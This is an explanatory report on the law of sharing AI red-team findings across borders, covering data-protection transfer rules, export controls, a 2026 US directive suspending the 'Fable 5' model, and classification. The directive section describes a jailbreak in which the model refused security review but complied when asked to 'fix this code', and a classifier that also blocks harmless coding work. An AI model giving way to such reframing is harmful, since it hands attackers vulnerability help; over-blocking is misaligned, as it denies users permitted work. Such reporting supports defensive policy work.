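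- Explicit consent. This can work for one user who reported a problem and whom the sender can ask. It's impractical for thousands of users, and a suspected attacker is unlikely to agree.
- Vital interests. A sender may transfer data to save someone's life, but only if the person the data concerns is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious patient qualifies. A user who simply hasn't answered an email probably doesn't.
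- Important reasons of public interest. EU law or the sender's national law must recognise the interest, so a foreign government's wish to have the data is not enough. The GDPR's own examples include exchanges between financial supervisors and tracing the contacts of people with infectious diseases, but not AI safety.
- Compelling legitimate interests. This is a last resort for a one-off transfer about a limited number of people. The sender must put safeguards in place and inform both its regulator and the people concerned.

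The compelling-interests exception is probably the best fit for a company facing an emergency. The EDPB's 2018 guidelines give the example of an organisation that has to protect its systems from serious immediate harm. The company must inform the regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. It can't use the exception for a weekly feed of incidents. Public authorities exercising their powers can't use either this exception or the one for consent.

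A European institute will therefore find it difficult to send logs to a government body in a country without an adequacy decision. The GDPR lets public authorities agree binding instruments or administrative arrangements with foreign counterparts, and securities regulators adopted an administrative arrangement in 2019. Negotiating one takes far longer than an emergency allows, so an institute would need to start before it had anything urgent to send.

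### China's export rules

China regulates outgoing data by quantity and sensitivity, and by who wants it. The Cyberspace Administration of China set the current general thresholds in March 2024. For personal data, an ordinary company counts the people whose data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the same year:

| Data sent abroad | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people | No filing or assessment |
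| Non-sensitive data about 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive data about fewer than 10,000 | File a standard contract or obtain certification |
| Non-sensitive data about 1 million people or more, or sensitive data about 10,000 or more | Pass a government security assessment |
| Any "important data" | Pass a government security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure generally need an assessment to transfer any amount of personal data abroad. Below the thresholds, a company must still tell people about the transfer, obtain separate consent where it relies on consent, and carry out its own impact assessment.

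China's exemption for sending abroad the data of fewer than 100,000 people covers only non-sensitive data, so a few transcripts could fall well under the threshold and still not qualify. Chinese law treats data about health, financial accounts, movements and children under 14 as sensitive, so one conversation about an illness can require a filed contract or certification. Another exception applies in emergencies, when a company has to send personal data abroad to protect someone's life, health or property. This could cover a warning about an attack in progress, but it would be harder to rely on for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

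"Important data" is data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or tampered with it, whether or not it concerns people. The 2024 rules reduced uncertainty about what counts by allowing companies to treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. A finding about a model that runs part of a power grid may still qualify, and redacting names doesn't help because the concern is the technical content. A security assessment nominally takes 45 working days after the authorities accept the application, but they can extend it.

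China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law also forbid anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. This applies to any amount of data, and the laws do not define such bodies in any detail. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so a Chinese company would have good reason to treat it as a law-enforcement body. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such powers. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, and a cautious lawyer might not distinguish CAISI from the department's enforcement branches. Companies can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) for a breach, and individuals can be fined too.

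These rules apply to data collected or stored in China. Foreign testers who run an openly released Chinese model on their own servers create their logs outside China, so they can usually report what they find without Chinese approval. However, they can't see how the model fails for its users in China. The developer can see those failures but is subject to all of the rules above. China also has separate rules on reporting software vulnerabilities.

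### The US bulk data rule

American restrictions depend mainly on the destination. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits transactions that give six "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies that those countries, or entities based there, own by half or more, and many people who live in them or work for them. It applies when a transaction, counted with others over the previous 12 months, involves more than:

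- 100 people's genetic data
- 1,000 people's biometric identifiers or other molecular data of certain kinds, or precise locations from 1,000 devices
- 10,000 people's health or financial data
- 100,000 people's ordinary identifiers in linked form, such as an email address together with an IP address

Data about government personnel or sensitive government sites can fall under the rule in any amount.

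A jailbreak report with a handful of transcripts would be well below these figures, but a large file of account logs might exceed them. The rule counts data even if the sender has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted it, so a dataset could be anonymous under the GDPR and still too large to send to a Chinese developer under American law.

The rule covers commercial dealings, mainly data sales and licensing, as well as vendor, employment and investment agreements. A free warning sent to DeepSeek about a flaw in its model would probably fall outside it. A paid contract with a Chinese testing firm might be covered, in which case it would at least have to meet federal security requirements. Official business of the US government is exempt, so CAISI has more freedom than a company. An American company that sells or licenses such data to a foreign buyer outside the six countries must also have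 the buyer agree not to resell it to those countries.

### India and South Korea

India, by contrast, allows transfers of personal data to any country that its government has not restricted, under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The Act's implementing rules, published in November 2025, add that the government may set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or any body it controls, which would include most safety institutes. The government may also require the largest data handlers to keep specified data in India. Under the original timetable, these provisions take effect in May 2027, so a developer planning a long-term exchange with institutes abroad should leave room for conditions that don't exist yet.

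South Korea permits exports of personal data on several grounds, including consent, certification and a finding by its regulator that the destination offers equivalent protection. In April 2025 the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including the text of their prompts, to a company in China without consent, and recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts destroyed. A Korean tester who sends real users' prompts abroad to demonstrate a flaw could face the same objection.

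*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University report funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, compared China, South Korea, Singapore and the UK and noted that "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. A sender should therefore tell the recipient exactly which details it removed and how, because "anonymised" may mean something different in the recipient's law.

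### What the limits cost defenders, and what they protect

The best-known evidence that these rules harm security comes from people who want data to move more freely. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* summarises two studies that its author co-wrote. The more widely quoted one, from 2025, examined 14 key controls in ISO 27001 and 27002, international information-security standards that many companies follow. It concluded that limits on sending cybersecurity information across borders would harm 13 of them.

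The controls are broad headings, such as access control or incident management. The authors reasoned about how a limit on transfers would interfere with each one, but did not compare companies' security before and after a law took effect. The count of 13 shows how widespread the interference might be, but not how bad. The authors were mainly concerned with "hard" localisation, an outright ban on sending data out, whereas most of the rules described above leave some lawful way to send it.

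The other study, published in 2024, modelled how long defenders take to notice an attack. In the model, halving the number of sensors collecting data more than doubled the average time to detection. This makes it plausible that losing foreign data slows defenders down, but the study doesn't show that any law has cut the number of sensors by half. One author was a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, which sells threat detection based on data from around the world.

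Delay matters more than it used to. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, showing that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and that a working attack now appears in about 20 hours. A 45-day security assessment is too slow for that pace, as is a contract that takes weeks to sign.

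Both studies are about the continuous streams of network data that security teams use to spot intruders, and most AI findings are different. An engineer can usually fix a jailbreak without knowing who discovered it, so the names can be removed with little loss. The rules are a much greater obstacle when the finding is about a person, such as an attacker who runs accounts with several developers in different countries. Redacting the email addresses, payment details and IP addresses then removes the evidence that the accounts belong together.

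The case for keeping the rules starts with the sensitivity of the logs. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and they rarely expect a foreign government to read them. The Court's 2020 ruling on transfers to the United States rested on the lack of an effective remedy for Europeans under American surveillance law. The EDPB warns that foreign intelligence agencies may not be bound by the limits that apply to domestic ones. A sender can't reliably recall a file once it has left, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The rules also give senders a reason to remove unnecessary data.

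That case is strongest for bulk logs and weakest for a few lines of technical text that happen to include a name. A hospital that recreates its failure with an invented letter can warn counterparts in Tokyo the same day without exposing its patient. A developer tracing an attacker across borders can't substitute invented data, so it should sign contract clauses and name recipients in its privacy notice before the first suspicious account appears.

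## Checking whether export controls apply

A finding with no personal data in it can still need an export licence. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning things with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. A sender subject to US law can work through these questions in order:

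1. Is the item technology, software or neither?
2. Has somebody already published it?
3. Is the recipient a foreign person?
4. Does the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response apply?
5. Has the government sent an is-informed letter, which is a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for stated exports?

The State and Energy Departments run separate controls on military and nuclear technology. These controls matter mostly when a jailbroken model has produced weapons instructions, and the sender can usually avoid them by deleting the instructions from the report.

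### Technology, software or neither

Broadly, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use a product or program, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Information needed for repairs can also count. Software means computer programs.

A sentence such as "this model gave prohibited help in seven of ten attempts" is neither software nor technology, because nobody could build, use or repair anything with it. Exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, is software. Jailbreak prompts are harder to classify. They are ordinary text, but a detailed explanation of why a prompt defeats a safeguard might be technology if the developer needs it to repair the model.

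Most technology and software can go to most countries without a licence. BIS publishes a list of items that need one for particular destinations. An unlisted item needs a licence mainly if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran, to a weapons programme, or to an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and institutions. Commerce added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025. An American tester may therefore need a licence to send Zhipu a detailed private report that could go to most other foreign developers without one.

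When Commerce put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the list in 2019, it temporarily authorised some vulnerability reports to the company, which suggests officials thought the listing would otherwise block them. Despite this authorisation, FIRST, the association of incident response teams, suspended Huawei's membership.

### Published information

Unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are available to the public without limits on further distribution. A paper on an open website qualifies. A manuscript submitted to a journal or conference also qualifies if the author intends to publish it once accepted. A similar exclusion covers university research meant for publication, but researchers can lose it by accepting limits on what they publish, for example in a developer's non-disclosure agreement.

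Export controls restrict private sharing more than publication. Sending a jailbreak privately to a single foreign engineer might raise an export-control problem, even though posting the same text publicly would not. Publishing a dangerous prompt to avoid paperwork would be irresponsible, but a sender can separate out whatever is already public and send that part immediately.

### Foreign persons and deemed exports

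Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

If a red team's report contains technology that needs a licence for India, the team also needs a licence to show it to an engineer from India who is working in San Francisco on a visa. This deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. For most findings the rule changes nothing, because the technology could be sent to the engineer's country without a licence anyway.

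### Vulnerability disclosure and incident response

Export controls once nearly restricted much ordinary security work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control technology for "intrusion software", a term that covers many exploits. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped renegotiate the text for the United States, writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The members added exemptions in 2017, and BIS included them when it adopted the controls into US law in 2022.

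The US export control list now covers tools for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the exploit itself. The technology controls don't apply when someone reports a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or exchanges necessary information with them about a cyber incident.

Three limits matter for AI findings:

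- The recipient must have a part in the repair. A developer or a CSIRT clearly does. A safety institute might, if it coordinates the response. A researcher who is merely curious does not.
- The exclusion covers technology, so an attack tool attached to the report needs another basis. BIS has a licence exception for cybersecurity items that may help, but it is narrower for government recipients in countries such as China.
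- The exclusion doesn't override the Entity List or an embargo.

A finding about cyber capabilities often involves two flaws that different organizations have to fix. If a jailbroken model writes an exploit for a web browser, the model's developer has to fix the safeguard and the browser's maker has to fix the browser. The exploit should go to the browser's maker, but the model's developer may need only the prompts and a description of the output.

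### Is-informed letters

A sender can answer the first four questions from public rules, but an is-informed letter takes effect immediately and is private, so outsiders may not know it exists. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule.

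A tester should ask the developer whether it has received such a letter. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recommends that customers' contracts require the developer to disclose any letter it has received and to tell them promptly if one arrives later. The same clause would suit an agreement that gives an outside tester access to a model.

### Applying the questions to four items

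| Item | Usual position under US rules | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | No licence, because a conclusion and severity rating are neither technology nor software | Technical detail that teaches the reader to make or use something controlled |
| Working exploit code | No licence for most recipients, and the disclosure exclusion helps with the explanation that comes with it | A recipient on the Entity List or in an embargoed country, or an attack tool built around the exploit |
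| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Outside the rules if the developer has published them; otherwise probably technology, but with no entry of their own on the list | A listed recipient, an embargoed country, a prohibited end use or an is-informed letter |
| Remote access to a model | No licence, under BIS's long-standing view that using software over the internet is not an export | An is-informed letter like the one that Anthropic received in June 2026 |

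A January 2025 rule created an export-control entry for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### British, European and Chinese rules

The UK and the EU take their dual-use lists largely from Wassenaar, so both control technology for intrusion software but exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Both lists also exclude information in the public domain. Emailing controlled technology abroad is an export, but neither the UK nor the EU has a general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in London can usually brief a foreign colleague in the same building without a licence. An EU-wide authorisation lets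 exporters who meet its registration and reporting conditions send most listed items to nine countries, including the UK, the United States and Japan.

China's Export Control Law applies when controlled items leave the country and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreigners. The second case resembles the American deemed-export rule. A separate catalogue of export-restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, such as those for recommending content to individual users. An ordinary jailbreak report is unlikely to contain these techniques, but a detailed account of why a safeguard failed could reveal how a Chinese developer built a restricted system.

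### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

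On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

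A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for allies or Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

The government already distrusted Anthropic over foreign access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

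Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

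### How dangerous the bypass was

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's research comes from Anthropic and from Moussouris, who got a copy from Anthropic. By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

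Anthropic describes a slightly more serious result. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The company then tried the same tasks on other models:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.
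- All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By the company's own measurement, the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders, and in July was still arguing that the restored model slowed them down. Both accounts can be true, because a classifier can block nearly every use of one technique and also block legitimate work that resembles it.

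Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US institute, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view seems to conflict with the decision to impose the controls. However, the wording is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's conclusion.

The government's stated reasons were much less specific. In his letter, Lutnick cited national security without explaining the danger. Unnamed officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. One source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

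Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different explanation to a House committee in July. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

The two sides may have been assessing different things. Anthropic assessed what this bypass had released, almost all of which an attacker could get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That suggests officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a better bypass. The comparison with weaker models addresses Amazon's report but not the risk of a better bypass.

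Outside opinion mostly favored Anthropic. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, although Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's paper. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose the reviewer.

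The export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the exports first and argue about the technical merits later. That argument is reasonable for a suspension of a few days if the danger is plausible, but it is a weaker defence of an order that lasted 18 days and began without a written explanation the developer could test.

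### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal authorities. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a part of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

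The military intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. Four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications go through, but that doesn't settle whether the Act's own process applied.

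The larger dispute is about what Anthropic would have exported. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, do not receive an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to a chatbot, whose user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

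Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory seems more promising, but it would support controls on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model.

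Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers to regulate remote access to controlled items, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud services. It could also affect how BIS treats access to AI models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version is narrower. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026)).

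Mayer Brown reads the proposed Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS doesn't already have the power to control remote access. The bill's Senate sponsors say more cautiously that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). Commerce could argue that existing law grants the power implicitly.

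Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. A court might have decided the matter, but Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is not impartial.

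The case produced no ruling, and lawyers disagree about how a similar case would end. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare soon after the order, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. Cremean (2026), a law review article on AI export controls, argues that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions. A developer that receives a similar letter will probably comply before challenging it in court, because a breach can bring criminal penalties and a lawsuit takes much longer than 90 minutes.

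### Testers outside the United States

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards before release. Under the order, the institute's staff needed a licence, like any other foreign users. Testers abroad could still describe what they had already found, but unlike CAISI, they could not rerun a prompt, check Amazon's technique or measure whether the new classifier worked.

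The EU also lost access to Mythos, just days after Anthropic had offered it in early June following weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order with EU law, which gives the AI Office published powers to demand access to models. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator.

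At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington takes similar action, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, told Yoo that concern was growing that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

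The delegates asked only for advance warning, not a veto. Even a few hours' notice might let an institute finish a test, save its logs or tell its own government that a model is about to become unavailable. But Washington has a reason to refuse, because a warning could also reveal a security concern before the US government had acted on it.

### Reporting a bypass after June 2026

The case shows that a government can respond to a finding by restricting the whole model, including for the people who reported the problem. It doesn't show that every jailbreak report will lead to export controls. Kessler denied that a phone call had caused this order, and officials already distrusted Anthropic. A reporter can reduce the risk of misunderstanding in a few ways.

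The most useful step is to run the same test on other models before sending the report. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was the main technical argument against the controls, but the company did not publish it in full until 18 days after the order. If the first report to officials had included the comparison, they could at least have considered it before the deadline.

It also helps to give the developer and the government the same written report, with a severity rating and a clear account of how much work the researchers did by hand. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Even an accurate summary from a chief executive, given on a call about another subject, is a poor substitute for the researchers' own description.

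Anyone reporting a flaw to Anthropic should now expect the US government to hear about it if it is serious. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by the company: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement goes further:

- It will give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
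- It will notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and send its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
- It will provide dedicated teams and a large amount of computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

The announcement contains no matching promise to foreign governments. A British or Japanese institute that reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic may therefore also be informing the US government, and should decide beforehand whether it accepts that. If it wants its own government or allied institutes to know, it has to tell them itself.

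Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. Testers abroad should save their evidence as they go and record the exact model version, because they may not be able to repeat the test.

### New controls since the directive

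Commerce has since issued a public rule on remote access, but it covers chips rather than models. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits on chip shipments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

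The rule does not settle whether letting a foreign person use an AI model is an export. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know the threshold. The November rule instead removed the only list entry written for AI models. Kessler told Congress in July to expect more rules on releasing frontier models, and said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order.

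## Handling findings that are or may become classified

Even if a finding needs no export licence and contains no personal data, a government may have marked it secret. Classification limits who may read information at home as well as abroad. A reader must normally hold a security clearance, which is official approval after a background check, and must also need to know that particular information for their work.

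### How a finding becomes secret

Most classified findings will probably come from government tests. The main US rules are set out in a 2009 executive order. It allows authorised officials to classify information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The three classification levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

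Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that a model can write a working attack on a commercial router. The model's success rate may be harmless on its own. The report becomes much more sensitive if it adds that the navy uses the router, or that the agency ran the test because an intercepted message showed a foreign service attacking the router. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not.

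An independent researcher's jailbreak usually stays unclassified, because the government neither owns nor controls it. Giving officials a copy doesn't ordinarily change that, although any analysis they add may be classified. This doesn't necessarily hold for a researcher who has signed a contract for classified work or used classified material to find the flaw.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about their design, manufacture or use as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to mark it, and the law covers private work too. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to secret files. The government dropped the case after others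 published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a broad rule.

A red-teamer who gets a model to produce plausible details of nuclear bomb design may be holding Restricted Data without knowing it. The details could also be wrong or long since declassified, but few people without a clearance can tell. The sensible course is to stop generating more, keep the output off shared systems, and ask the US Energy Department what to do without repeating the details in the message. The transcript should not be sent abroad until the department replies.

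### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

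The second was a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The section says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, though DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) suggests similar arrangements could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

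The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not just before the public launch. So if a developer follows the framework, even a foreign institute that is a trusted partner will normally get the model later than the US government.

The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't mention allied governments, and it is vague about who decides what is appropriate. In a letter, the Office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) interprets the order as giving that decision to the NSA director, but the only decision the text clearly gives the director is which models are covered.

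### How officials have carried it out

Public reporting shrank within days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials had told CAISI, the US institute, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI had been fairly open until then. In September 2025, NIST described security tests that CAISI had run with the UK institute on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies published the improvements they had made as a result.

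Leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. The order had called for classified benchmarking, but it had not asked for a secret framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives these details:

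- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had defined neither term clearly.
- Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to be left out.
- Companies submit a version close to launch, and officials from several bodies review it.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have only limited access to it during the review.

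Participation is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only", since companies had seen Commerce impose export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also complained of a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted by Nolan).

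At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### What allies have seen

There is no public sign that the US government has given any ally the results of its classified benchmarks, though intelligence agencies may have exchanged some privately. Most of the public information is about access to the models.

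In September the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official defended the request to Politico by saying that both developers are American and that the White House had treated earlier frontier models the same way. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations at first, and didn't give it to the British institute.

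The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again let the institute test models before release, which helps the British form their own view but doesn't give them the American results. Two days after the Telegraph report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

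Some joint work has continued in public. The British and American institutes published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, after the reported pause. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes their conclusion in a letter to Commerce that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Keeping the results secret would have achieved little, because Kimi K3 has open weights and anybody with enough computing power could run the tests. Khanna also complains that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models.

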